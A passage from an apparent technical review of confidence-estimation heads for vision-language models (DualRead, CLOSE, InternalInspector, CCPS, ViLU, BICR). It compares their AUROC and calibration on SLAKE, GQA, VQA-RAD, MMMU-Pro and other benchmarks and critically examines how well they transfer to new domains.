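with $\kappa = 0.1$. An image token whose cosine similarity with the answer is 0.6 gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of one at 0.4 (here $e$ is the usual constant). If the answer is "liver", the hope is that the sum draws mostly on the patches that show the liver, although nothing in the method guarantees this.

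Another linear head, $f$, reads four vectors: the plain average $\bar v$ of the image-token states, the weighted sum $e$, the element-by-element product of $a$ and $e$, and their absolute difference. Its output corrects the first estimate:

$$\ell_{\text{post}} = \ell_{\text{state}} + f(\bar v,\; e,\; a \odot e,\; |a - e|)$$

The final score applies temperature scaling to each estimate and averages the log-odds:

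$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\ell_{\text{pre}}}{T_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\ell_{\text{post}}}{T_{\text{post}}}\right)$$

If the scaled estimates are 0.9 before the answer and 0.3 after it, the final score is 0.66.

The next table gives the AUROC of each part on the 1,061 SLAKE test questions, averaged over three training runs. All scores in a column are for answers from the same frozen model.

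| Score | Qwen3-VL-2B | MedGemma-1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.535 | 0.506 |
| State before the answer | 0.926 | 0.914 |
| State after the answer | 0.928 | 0.934 |
| State after the answer, with image correction | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Before and after combined | 0.952 | 0.947 |

The difference between 0.535 and 0.952 is large, but the stated confidence is an easy baseline to beat. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but not accurate confidence ratings. In the run that Xie and colleagues examined, Qwen3-VL-2B stated full confidence in 1,060 of its 1,061 answers, so its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, although a classifier could still do so using its hidden states.

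DualRead's lead on SLAKE is smaller against stronger baselines. For Qwen3-VL-2B, agreement among eight repeated samples had an AUROC of 0.831, while a version of SAPLMA that reads a single state after the answer, at 62.5% of the model's depth, reached 0.942. Most of DualRead's success on SLAKE therefore comes from reading a hidden state at all, and its more elaborate design adds about 0.01 to the AUROC.

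Within that design, the image correction helps most. It adds 0.019 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.011 for MedGemma. For Qwen3-VL-2B, it also makes the score fall more often when a swapped image makes the answer wrong. Adding the state from before the answer gains only 0.005 and 0.002, respectively, about as much as the results vary between training runs.

### Outside SLAKE

Xie and colleagues then applied the same heads, unchanged, to six other medical datasets. The average AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.666 for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 0.947 to 0.647 for MedGemma. Calibration also worsened, with the ECE for Qwen3-VL-2B rising from 0.031 to 0.217. The simpler SAPLMA head had a higher average AUROC than DualRead for both models, at 0.697 and 0.687.

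DualRead's AUROC varied widely between datasets. For Qwen3-VL-2B, it was 0.784 on pathology questions from PATH-VQA but 0.520 on ReXVQA, a set of four-option questions about chest X-rays. The model answered only 28% of the ReXVQA questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Before the reinforcement learning, the original Qwen3-VL-2B had an average AUROC of 0.696 on the same six datasets, computed from the probabilities of its confidence ratings. Its answers differed from the retrained model's, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the retraining badly damaged the stated confidence and that DualRead did not fully make up for the loss on unfamiliar questions.

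Repeated sampling also holds up better outside SLAKE. On VQA-RAD, a radiology question set, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for Qwen3-VL-2B, compared with 0.728 for DualRead. For MedGemma, DualRead scored higher, at 0.756 compared with 0.739 for sampling. Sampling requires eight extra answers per question, while DualRead requires one extra pass over an answer the model has already written.

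Even these VQA-RAD figures overstate how well the head separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 64% of the closed questions (such as yes/no questions) correctly, but only 16% of the open ones. DualRead's AUROC was 0.641 within the closed questions and 0.554 within the open ones. A score based only on question type would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on the whole set, as high as DualRead's. For MedGemma, such a score would reach about 0.77, higher than DualRead's. The difference in accuracy between question types may also raise the AUROC of repeated sampling.

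On SLAKE, by contrast, a score based only on whether a question is open or closed would reach an AUROC of only about 0.66 for Qwen3-VL-2B. DualRead reached 0.973 within the open questions and 0.841 within the closed ones, so it distinguishes between answers to the same type of question on the kind of data it was trained on.

### Reading while the model writes

A model can mention a dozen objects in a caption and invent one of them, and a single score computed before the caption is written cannot show which one. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) therefore reads the hidden state during generation, at the first token of each object the model mentions.

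Their classifier is linear and learns without correctness labels. Four automatic signals rank the objects by suspicion, one of which measures how much the state changes when a gray image replaces the picture. Training treats the most suspicious 12.5% as invented and the least suspicious half as real. Across four models, the classifier worked best with states from 40–60% of the model's depth, and so did a comparison classifier trained on correctness labels. In tests by Kogilathota and colleagues, the best layer was deeper for most models. The tasks differ, and earlier research cited by Wang and Lai found that information about specific objects reaches the text positions mainly in the middle layers.

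Wang and Lai also have the model check each object it mentioned, giving it only the image and a question such as "Is there a cup in this image?" The models answered "no" for 44–62% of the objects they had invented, and their probability of answering "yes" separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90–0.95. P(True) did far worse in the earlier tests, perhaps because judging whether one object is present is simpler than judging whether a whole answer is true.

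Combining the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.92–0.96. The average gain is small because it comes mostly from invented objects that the model affirms when asked. The hidden-state classifier ranked 68–82% of these among the riskiest 35% of objects, compared with 17–29% of the real objects that the model affirmed.

The full system stops the model when an object looks too risky and makes it write something else. Without it, Qwen3-VL-8B invented 313 objects in 500 captions, after Wang and Lai corrected the count for known mistakes. With the system set to refuse about 20% of objects, 84 invented objects remained when it used self-questioning alone and 67 when it used the combined score. The combined score also removed fewer real objects, 47 instead of 58.

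Some of what the hidden states add may come from a word's position in the caption, because LVLMs invent more objects toward the end. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used position alone as a score for detecting invented objects and found an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models. Five detectors that use internal signals averaged between 0.73 and 0.81. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, two of these detectors, both based on how much the model attends to earlier tokens, worked almost as well when a blank gray image replaced the picture. Both fell to near chance when the prompt asked for the smallest objects first, which moved the invented objects to earlier positions.

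Chen and colleagues did not test Wang and Lai's classifier, but one of the classifier's four training signals measures how far the model's state has drifted from the image since the start of the caption, and that drift may well grow with position. Self-questioning does not allow position to serve as a shortcut in this way, because the question leaves out the caption.

### Before or after?

Reading the hidden state before the model answers takes little time; Kogilathota and colleagues measured 10–15 milliseconds for their head. A head that reads after the answer can't run until the model has finished writing it. DualRead then needs another pass through the model, although a system could avoid this by saving the hidden states as the model writes.

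A head that reads the hidden state before the model answers cannot base its score on the answer. This is less of a drawback when the model always picks the most likely token and answers in a word or two, because the state then largely determines the answer.

On SLAKE, reading the final-layer state after the answer instead of before it raised the AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.020 for MedGemma, even though both models wrote some reasoning first. In tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, P(IK), which reads the state before the answer, outperformed SAPLMA, which reads it afterward, though P(IK) was tuned more. Short answers therefore seem to add little information, probably because these heads mostly estimate how well the model handles a question, which is already determined when the prompt ends.

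For short answers, the head can sensibly read a hidden state before the model answers, so that the system can reject the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. It can also read a later state if the extra computation is acceptable. The best argument for the later read is the image correction in DualRead, which compares the image with a specific answer. For captions and other long texts, the head has to read during or after generation to identify which statement is wrong.

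### Can the model know that it is wrong?

A head shows that a classifier, given thousands of labelled answers, can find a pattern in the hidden states that tends to accompany errors. This is narrower than the common claim that the model knows when it is wrong, because the model may not use that pattern, and the pattern may have nothing to do with error as such.

In the card questions, Dai and colleagues could predict which items belonged to the correct set with an AUROC of 0.685–0.729, better than they could predict whether the model would find that set. They don't conclude from this that the model had solved the problem internally, because separate guesses about each item may not form a valid set. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) also warns that being able to read a fact from a state doesn't establish that the model will use it.

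Zhou and colleagues directly tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B uses the count information in its hidden states. They replaced the last-token state from the ordinary picture with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this hardly changed the model's preference between the two counts. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36. The true count was therefore often readable at layers where replacing the state had little effect on the answer.

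The self-questioning results of Wang and Lai come closer to what people ordinarily mean by knowing. When a model mentions a cup that isn't in the image, then answers "no" when asked whether there is one, it can make the right judgment without a trained classifier but didn't apply it while writing. For the other 38–56% of invented objects, the model answers "yes" about as confidently as it does for real ones. A classifier can still detect many of these errors from the hidden states, even though the model's answers give no usable sign of doubt.

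A head that has found a general sign of error should keep working when the questions change, but a head that has learned which questions the model usually gets wrong needs new labels for each new kind of question. The second case better explains DualRead's drop from 0.952 to 0.666.

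## Heads that use all layers, perturbations or blanked images

A head that reads one final-layer state uses only a small part of what the LVLM computes. InternalInspector reads every layer instead, and CCPS perturbs the final state and measures how the model's output changes. Both were developed for text-only models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues adapted them to LVLMs as comparisons for their own head, BICR, which is trained on runs with both the real image and a black one.

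### Reading every layer

Each layer of a language model computes two updates for a token position and adds them to the state from the layer below. The attention update $a^{(\ell)}$ brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward update $m^{(\ell)}$ processes the position on its own:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

*InternalInspector I²* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) saves all three vectors, $h$, $a$ and $m$, from every layer at one token, which in the LVLM version is the last token of the answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the input is 36 × 4,096 × 3 = 442,368 numbers, 108 times as many as in a single state.

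InternalInspector treats these numbers as a picture with one row per layer, one column per entry of the vector and three colour channels. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network for images, condenses the picture into 512 numbers, and a smaller network turns those into a confidence score. The classifier has 11.3 million weights whichever LVLM it is used with, because ResNet18 averages over the rows and columns at the end.

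A convolution combines neighbouring entries, which makes sense across layers but not within a hidden state, where the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Beigi and colleagues also tried a Transformer, which does not depend on neighbouring entries in this way, and it did almost as well.

Training combines the usual log loss with a contrastive loss. Let $z$ be the encoder's summary of one answer, $z^+$ its summary of another answer with the same correctness label, and $z^-$ its summary of an answer with the opposite label. The contrastive loss for $z$ is

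$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)}{\sum_{z^-}\exp(z\cdot z^-/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as answers with the same label get similar summaries and answers with different labels get dissimilar ones.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B, a text-only model, using six benchmarks. At a cutoff of 0.5, InternalInspector correctly classified an average of 79.0% of the answers as right or wrong, compared with 59.9% for SAPLMA. Without the contrastive loss, its average fell to 62.7%, so most of the 19-point lead depends on that loss, and reading all the layers adds little without it. A SAPLMA head trained with the same loss would have been a useful comparison.

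Which vectors were most informative depended on the task. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, attention updates alone gave an accuracy of 72.8% and feed-forward updates alone gave 61.5%. On TriviaQA, which tests remembered facts, the figures were 50.4% and 70.3%. Using all three kinds of vector worked best everywhere. Adding feed-forward updates to the states and attention updates raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 61.3% to 75.1%, even though, by the equation above, these already determine the feed-forward updates at every layer after the first. The encoder must therefore detect some patterns more easily when it gets the feed-forward updates directly.

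The researchers also give a mathematical argument for reading internal states. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the states reveal about the true answer than the model's written answer does. Let $\epsilon$ be the uncertainty about the true answer that remains once we know the written answer and whether it is correct. Then

$$I(C;\Theta \mid X, Y) \ge \Delta - \epsilon$$

The left side is the information that the states $\Theta$ add about correctness $C$ when we know the question $X$ and the answer $Y$. For a yes/no question, $\epsilon$ is zero, because a wrong "yes" means the true answer is "no". A wrong answer to an open question leaves many possible true answers, so $\epsilon$ can exceed $\Delta$, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Beigi and colleagues assume that $\Delta$ is large, citing earlier research, and do not measure it.

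The patterns transferred poorly between tasks. Average accuracy was 80.4% when training and test questions came from the same dataset, 69.9% when they came from different datasets of the same type, and 58.8% when the training data included only other types of task. Always giving the more common verdict would score at least 50%. In the LVLM tests, InternalInspector's average AUROC was 74.9%, slightly below P(IK)'s 76.6%.

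The method also needs far more storage. Storing 20,000 single states from Qwen3-VL-8B takes 330 megabytes, while InternalInspector's inputs would take about 35 gigabytes at the same precision. Like SAPLMA, it cannot produce a score until the answer is complete.

### Disturbing the final state

CCPS starts from the idea that the state behind a reliable answer should withstand a small disturbance. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, take the final-layer state $h$ that produced each answer token $t$. They then find the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest and move the state along it in five steps:

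$$d = \frac{\nabla_h\bigl[-\log P(t \mid h)\bigr]}{\bigl\lVert\nabla_h\bigl[-\log P(t \mid h)\bigr]\bigr\rVert}, \qquad h_s = h + 4s\,d, \qquad s = 1, \dots, 5$$

The last step is 20 units from the original state. At each step, the model's output layer converts the disturbed state into new token probabilities.

Suppose "left" and "right" are the only possible tokens in the horse example. The output layer multiplies the state by one vector for each token, $w_{\text{left}}$ and $w_{\text{right}}$. If the model answers "left", a step of length $\varepsilon$ reduces that token's lead in logits by $\varepsilon\,\lVert w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{right}}\rVert$. If the lead is 3 and the two vectors are 0.5 apart, the first step reduces the lead to 1 and the probability of "left" from 0.95 to 0.73. The second reduces the lead to −1, so the model would answer "right".

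In this case, the disturbance adds no information to the original probabilities. The answer flips at a distance equal to the lead divided by 0.5, so it always flips later when the lead is larger. With a full vocabulary, other tokens can overtake the answer, and the effect of the disturbance becomes more complicated. But the disturbed states pass only through the output layer, so CCPS never tests how the disturbance would affect the rest of the model.

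CCPS describes each token with 75 numbers, such as the original entropy, the distance at which the top token changes, and how far the probabilities move. A convolutional classifier takes these numbers for the whole answer and outputs the confidence score. The classifier has only 21,778 weights in the LVLM version. Training starts with a contrastive loss and then switches to a log loss.

On text-only models with 8 to 32 billion weights, CCPS often did much better than earlier methods. For Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, CCPS reached an AUROC of 81.6%, compared with 65.3% for LitCab, which learns a correction to the model's logits. On open-ended versions of the questions, CCPS reached 66.6%, less than the 69.3% of a method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the original entropy and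 several measures taken after the disturbance were consistently important inputs.

In the LVLM tests, CCPS had an average AUROC of 63.1%, the lowest of the trained heads, possibly because the tests kept the original five steps and distance of 20. According to the 2025 paper, these settings may need retuning for other models. The LVLM version was also trained only on GQA, while the text-only version was trained on a large collection of question sets.

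CCPS computes a gradient for each answer token and then runs the output layer five more times. This takes less computation than generating several more answers, but much more than applying a small network to a saved state.

### A comparison from image classification

A confidence head for a CLIP-type classifier can also use the labels that the classifier rejected. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, use the classifier's image vector $v$, the text vector of the predicted label, and a weighted mixture of all the label vectors $t_1, \dots, t_K$. The weights depend on the image:

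$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\bigl((W_Q v)^\top (W_K t_j)/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}{\sum_k \exp\bigl((W_Q v)^\top (W_K t_k)/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j W_V t_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. If CLIP labels a container ship as an ocean liner, the mixture $c$ can reflect that "container ship" was a close alternative. A four-layer network takes $v$, $c$ and the predicted label's vector as input and outputs the probability that the prediction is wrong.

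ViLU weights errors less heavily than most confidence heads do. The usual weight is the ratio of correct to incorrect predictions, which is 4 for a classifier with 80% accuracy. ViLU uses the logarithm of one plus that ratio, which is 1.61. With a perfect fit, a prediction with a 20% chance of being wrong then gets a failure score of 0.29, compared with 0.50 under the usual weight.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs with a thousand labels, a head that used only the image vector had an AUROC of 78.7%, worse than the 80.8% from CLIP's own top probability. Adding the predicted label raised the head's AUROC to 88.8%, and adding the mixture raised it further to 89.5%. On CC12M, a set of captioned web images where the candidate captions change from batch to batch, the mixture helped more, increasing AUROC from 88.9% to 95.2%.

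ViLU also transferred poorly. Lafon and colleagues trained a version on CC12M, with CLIP's top probability as an extra input, and applied it unchanged to twelve image datasets. At a 95% true positive rate, its false positive rate averaged 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the top probability alone. ViLU was better on eight datasets and worse on four. When it was trained separately on each dataset, its average was about 30% over a slightly larger collection.

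This design does not apply directly to an LVLM that answers in free text, because there is no list of alternative answers. It could work for multiple-choice questions, where each option has its own text.

### Training with a black image

An ordinary confidence head learns only from runs with the real image, so it has no examples of the states the LVLM produces when the image contributes nothing. BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking), which Khanmohammadi and colleagues introduced in May 2026, adds such examples to training.

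For each training question, the frozen LVLM processes the prompt twice, once with the real image and once with a solid black image of the same size. Both times, the researchers save the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt. The head is a small network like P(IK), and it scores both states with the same weights. Let $p_i$ be the score with the real image and $b_i$ the score with the black one. Training minimizes

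$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bce}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brier}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

The first two terms use only the real-image scores $p_i$. They are the usual log loss with class weight $w = n_-/n_+$, and the Brier score. The ranking loss compares the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (p_i - b_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

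For a correct answer, the real-image score should exceed the black-image score by at least the margin $\gamma$. If the margin is 0.2, scores of 0.75 with the real image and 0.70 with the black one differ by only 0.05, so the penalty is 0.15. Scores of 0.75 and 0.40 differ by more than the margin, so there is no penalty. A head that relied only on the question would give both states the same score and receive the full penalty of 0.2 for every correct answer.

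The head can reduce this loss by raising $p_i$ or lowering $b_i$. Raising $p_i$ also tends to raise the scores of wrong answers with similar states, which the other two losses penalize. Lowering $b_i$ is often easier because no other part of the training uses it.

An automated search chooses $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for each LVLM. Average values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 and those of $\gamma$ from 0.09 to 0.17, so the ranking loss is a modest addition. For Qwen3-VL-8B, $w$ is 0.29 and the average $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are 0.26 and 0.20. With these values and a margin of 0.2, a correct answer with scores of 0.75 and 0.70 contributes about 0.084 through the log loss, 0.016 through the Brier term and 0.039 through the ranking loss. (The last figure allows for the fact that the ranking loss averages over correct answers only.)

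### Why only correct answers count

The factor $y_i$ removes wrong answers from the ranking loss. Suppose the LVLM confuses another figure in the horse photograph with the person on the road and answers "right". This answer is based on the image, but it is wrong and should get a low score. Requiring the real-image score to be 0.2 higher than the black-image score could raise the confidence in this mistake. The opposite requirement would not make sense either, because blacking out the image does not make a wrong answer more likely to be correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest trying a separate rule for wrong answers but did not test one.

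The rule for correct answers is also imperfect, because the LVLM would have given some of them without the image. The researchers do not grade the LVLM's answers to the black image, so the ranking loss requires a gap even when the answer would have been the same. The loss only discourages confidence that remains when the image is removed, so the black-image score does not estimate accuracy without the image.

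### One pass in use

After training, BICR needs only the real image. The LVLM processes the prompt once, and the head scores the final state before the model writes anything. The researchers run the black images through the LVLM only once and reuse the saved states for every training run.

The table compares the computing resources each method needs for Qwen3-VL-8B. The numbers of weights for P(IK) and BICR are averages over five training runs, because the search produced different network sizes.

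| Head | Input | Weights | Work for each new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | Final state at the end of the prompt | 3.0 million | One small network |
| InternalInspector | Three vectors per layer at the end of the answer | 11.3 million | One convolutional network |
| CCPS | Final state at each answer token | 21,778 | A gradient and five output-layer runs per token, then a small network |
| BICR | Final state at the end of the prompt | 0.6 million | One small network |

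The single pass also means BICR cannot check whether a particular answer depends on the image, because it does not compare the two images for a new question. It can only apply what it learned from the training pairs to the one state it receives.

### What each loss contributes

Khanmohammadi and colleagues removed the added losses separately and together. The table gives averages over the five LVLMs, with five training runs for each.

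| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 7.09% | 0.184 | 78.63% |
| Without the Brier term | 8.48% | 0.190 | 78.02% |
| Without the ranking loss | 8.13% | 0.196 | 75.31% |
| Log loss only | 9.15% | 0.199 | 75.25% |

The ranking loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement in AUROC, and its effect is statistically significant (p < 0.001). With all test questions pooled, neither the ranking loss nor the Brier term significantly affects calibration error (ECE). When each benchmark counts equally, the ranking loss significantly reduces ECE, but the Brier term has no significant effect on any measure.

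The effect of the ranking loss also varies between LVLMs. It raised AUROC by 6.0 points for LLaVA-NeXT-13B but by only 1.3 for Gemma-3-27B. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised AUROC by 2.9 points but worsened calibration, increasing ECE from 4.9% to 8.9%.

The ranking loss applies only to correct answers, but it mainly lowered the confidence of wrong ones. With the loss, average confidence fell from 49.2% to 41.6% for wrong answers and from 72.2% to 70.2% for correct ones. This suggests that the states behind many wrong answers share features with those from black images.

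The 3.3-point drop in AUROC probably overstates the benefit of the ranking loss. BICR beats P(IK), which was tuned the same way but uses only the log loss, by 2.1 points. The version of BICR with only the log loss should be nearly equivalent to P(IK) but scored 1.3 points lower, a difference that must come from training details or chance.

### Five substitute images

The researchers also trained BICR on Qwen3-VL-8B with four other substitutes for the real image.

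| Substitute | What remains of the original | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Solid black | Nothing | 80.1% |
| Shuffled pixels | The colours, but not their arrangement | 72.2% |
| Random noise | Nothing | 70.4% |
| Heavy blur | Broad areas of colour and light | 70.1% |
| Solid white | Nothing | 67.8% |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the substitute should contain as little information as possible. But a white image did worst, even though it contains no more information than a black one.

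It is harder to explain why the head for Qwen3-VL-8B had a higher AUROC with no ranking loss (77.2%) than with any of the four alternatives. The search could set the weight of the ranking loss as low as 0.01, which nearly switches it off, so an unhelpful alternative should not lower the AUROC this much.

The other figures from these runs point to a likely cause. With the white image, the head classified 69.1% of answers correctly at a cutoff of 0.5, so it misclassified 30.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, so the head must have recognized correct answers amounting to at least 37.8% of the total. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would then be at least 0.71:

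$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{errors}} \ge \frac{2 \times 0.378}{2 \times 0.378 + 0.309} \approx 0.71$$

TP is the share of all answers that the head correctly accepts. The paper reports an F1 of 0.37, which is possible only if these runs counted wrong answers as the positive class. If the labels were also reversed in training, the ranking loss applied to wrong answers instead of correct ones, and the runs tested a different method. The comparison therefore cannot show that black is the best choice.

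### Is a black image too unnatural?

Solid black images are rare in ordinary use, and their hidden states may differ from those of photographs for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. The head could therefore satisfy the ranking loss by learning to give unusual images low scores, without learning to detect when an answer does not depend on the image.

The gain in AUROC partly answers this objection. All the test questions came with real images, so a head that had learned only to recognize solid black would have gained nothing. But a head that had learned to give lower scores to any image unlike a GQA photograph could still have gained. Medical scans and financial charts are unlike GQA photographs, and the LVLMs make more mistakes on them. Lower scores for those images would raise the pooled AUROC even if the head could not tell right from wrong answers within each benchmark.

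The results within benchmarks suggest that novelty is not the whole explanation. The ranking loss still significantly improves AUROC when AUROC is computed separately for each benchmark and then averaged. BICR's ranking advantage is also most consistent on GQA and POPE, which both use everyday photographs. On the harder medical, financial and college-level questions, its ranking advantage is less consistent, and its main advantage is better calibration. But a head that simply lowered its scores for unfamiliar images would produce much the same pattern on those benchmarks.

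The white and noise images are as unnatural as the black one, so they could have tested the objection further, but the apparent labelling problem makes their results hard to use. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the difference between the real-image and black-image states a proxy for image use, not a direct measurement.

A stronger test would train the head with an unrelated photograph as the substitute. The photograph would look natural but usually contain no evidence about the question, so the head could not reduce the ranking loss just by detecting that an image looks unusual. The researchers would have to exclude pairs in which the second photograph supports the same answer, which often happens with yes/no questions.

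## How well heads transfer to new benchmarks and domains

A bank or hospital with no graded answers of its own can only use a head that someone else trained on other images. Three studies from 2026 test how well this works by training heads on everyday photographs and applying them, with no further training, to other kinds of questions. *Grounded or Guessing?* tests them on a broad mix of benchmarks, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' finance study on charts and documents, and *Adapt or Calibrate?* on medical images.

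The three studies come from one research group, so their findings are not independent. Khanmohammadi and Ghassemi of Michigan State University co-wrote all three, and the group also developed two of the heads compared, BICR and CCPS. However, the finance and medical studies both report conditions in which BICR does poorly, so they don't present only favorable results for the group's own method.

### One design for three studies

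All three studies use the same five models, from Qwen3-VL-8B to Gemma-3-27B. They train every head on 20,000 graded GQA answers per model, with five random seeds. The models generate at most 64 tokens per answer, and GPT-5-mini judges the answers in all three studies.

Three methods that need no training serve as baselines for the heads: P(True), self-rating and a prompt ensemble, which averages confidence over paraphrases of the question. The medical study adds two scores computed from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

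Only *Grounded or Guessing?* includes P(IK), the plain head that reads the state at the end of the prompt. The finance and medical studies therefore do not show whether training with black images gives BICR any advantage over an ordinary head of the same design. They also average the scores from the five training runs before evaluating them, which usually improves measured performance a little. *Grounded or Guessing?* evaluates each run separately and averages the results.

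The judge may be less reliable on specialist material. In the finance study, one researcher graded 100 answers, many of them exact numbers or text read from a figure, and agreed with the judge on 94.8%. In the medical study, a non-expert agreed with the judge on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers. In most of the medical disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the non-expert accepted. If the non-expert was right, the scores look slightly more overconfident than they are.

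### A broad mix of benchmarks

Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their general benchmark VLCB, short for Vision-Language Model Confidence Estimation Benchmark. Its 30,514 test questions come from seven sets:

- 12,568 from GQA;
- 9,000 from POPE;
- 4,549 from GMAI-MMBench;
- 1,720 from the four-option version of MMMU-Pro and 1,725 from the ten-option version;
- 892 from the English part of MME-Finance;
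- 60 from LLaVA-in-the-Wild.

They compute each measure on all of a model's answers together and then average over the five models.

| Method | Training | AUROC (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | GQA | 78.6 | 7.1 |
| P(IK) | GQA | 76.6 | 9.3 |
| InternalInspector | GQA | 74.9 | 8.3 |
| SAPLMA | GQA | 72.9 | 12.2 |
| Self-rating | None | 65.6 | 27.5 |
| CCPS | GQA | 63.1 | 15.3 |
| Prompt ensemble | None | 60.0 | 18.5 |
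| P(True) | None | 55.7 | 38.0 |

By these figures, every head except CCPS ranks answers much better than the untrained methods do. BICR has the highest AUROC for each of the five models, and its lead over every other head is statistically significant.

The CCPS average includes one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on which training failed. CCPS had an AUROC of 44.9% on that model, worse than guessing, and its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points across the five runs on POPE. Over the other four models, CCPS averaged 67.6%, still below the other heads.

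### Familiar and new questions

GQA supplies 41% of the test questions. The heads were trained on 20,000 other questions of the same kind, so a good result on GQA is not evidence of transfer. The next table separates GQA from the other benchmarks. Its last two columns average the results on POPE, GMAI-MMBench, MME-Finance and the two versions of MMMU-Pro, all weighted equally. LLaVA-in-the-Wild is too small to include.

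| Method | AUROC on GQA (%) | ECE on GQA (%) | AUROC on new benchmarks (%) | ECE on new benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 76.6 | 9.6 | 66.4 | 14.6 |
| P(IK) | 76.2 | 4.9 | 66.8 | 24.5 |
| SAPLMA | 75.1 | 6.5 | 63.8 | 26.2 |
| InternalInspector | 72.7 | 5.0 | 61.1 | 20.6 |
| CCPS | 66.0 | 9.0 | 57.8 | 32.7 |
| P(True) | 58.5 | 33.8 | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| Self-rating | 56.3 | 27.0 | 60.5 | 42.6 |
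| Prompt ensemble | 58.8 | 17.0 | 55.8 | 39.3 |

The best heads rank answers far better than P(True) does on familiar questions, but on new benchmarks their AUROC falls by about 10 points and P(True) matches them. BICR's 23-point lead over P(True) in the pooled results therefore overstates its advantage on new benchmarks, where it has no lead on average.

Calibration also gets worse on new benchmarks. The ECE of P(IK) rises from 4.9% on GQA to 24.5% elsewhere. BICR has a higher ECE than P(IK) on GQA, but its ECE rises much less on new benchmarks. Its scores there are still off by about 15 points on average, though the untrained methods do far worse.

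BICR's AUROC is 2.1 points higher than P(IK)'s when all the questions are pooled, but only 0.4 points higher within GQA and slightly lower, on average, on the new benchmarks. Most of its pooled advantage must therefore come from comparisons between answers from different benchmarks, probably because it gives lower scores to answers on hard benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro.

That is useful to someone whose questions are as mixed as VLCB's, but a radiology department that asks only about scans would gain little from it. On GMAI-MMBench, P(IK) has a slightly higher average AUROC than BICR (63.8% compared with 62.5%), but BICR has a lower ECE (14.5% compared with 20.1%).

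### Large differences between benchmarks

The average for new benchmarks combines very different results. This table gives the AUROC of two heads and P(True) for a fairly strong model and a weak one.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B: P(IK) | BICR | P(True) | DeepSeek-VL2: P(IK) | BICR | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 78.1 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 58.8 |
| POPE | 81.2 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 53.5 |
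| GMAI-MMBench | 68.4 | 64.7 | 60.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 57.6 |
| MME-Finance (English) | 71.0 | 70.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 65.8 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 76.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 65.8 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 74.4 |

Both heads do even better on POPE than on GQA. POPE is a new benchmark for them, but its questions, like GQA's, are about ordinary objects in everyday photographs. The other four rows are a better test of transfer to different kinds of images or problems, and the heads' AUROC is at most 71% in all of them.

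For DeepSeek-VL2 on MMMU-Pro, both heads rank answers worse than chance, so wrong answers tend to get higher scores than correct ones. At a cutoff of 0.5, BICR correctly classifies 84.1% of the answers to the ten-option questions as right or wrong. But rejecting every answer would also be correct more than 80% of the time, because DeepSeek-VL2 gets only about 11–19% of the MMMU-Pro questions right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn against treating these results as a success at ranking.

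P(True) does surprisingly well on the same questions, probably because it does rank the answers, even though its scores are all far too high. The researchers instead call the result an artifact, arguing that P(True) gives nearly every answer a very high score, which can produce a high AUROC by accident on a small dataset. This is doubtful because a nearly constant score should have an AUROC near 50%. On the ten-option set, which has about 1,700 questions, the AUROC of P(True) for DeepSeek-VL2 is about 24 points above chance, with a standard error of roughly 2 points. LLaVA-NeXT-13B and InternVL3.5-14B show the same pattern, with AUROCs of 68–78% for P(True) on the two versions.

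### Financial charts and documents

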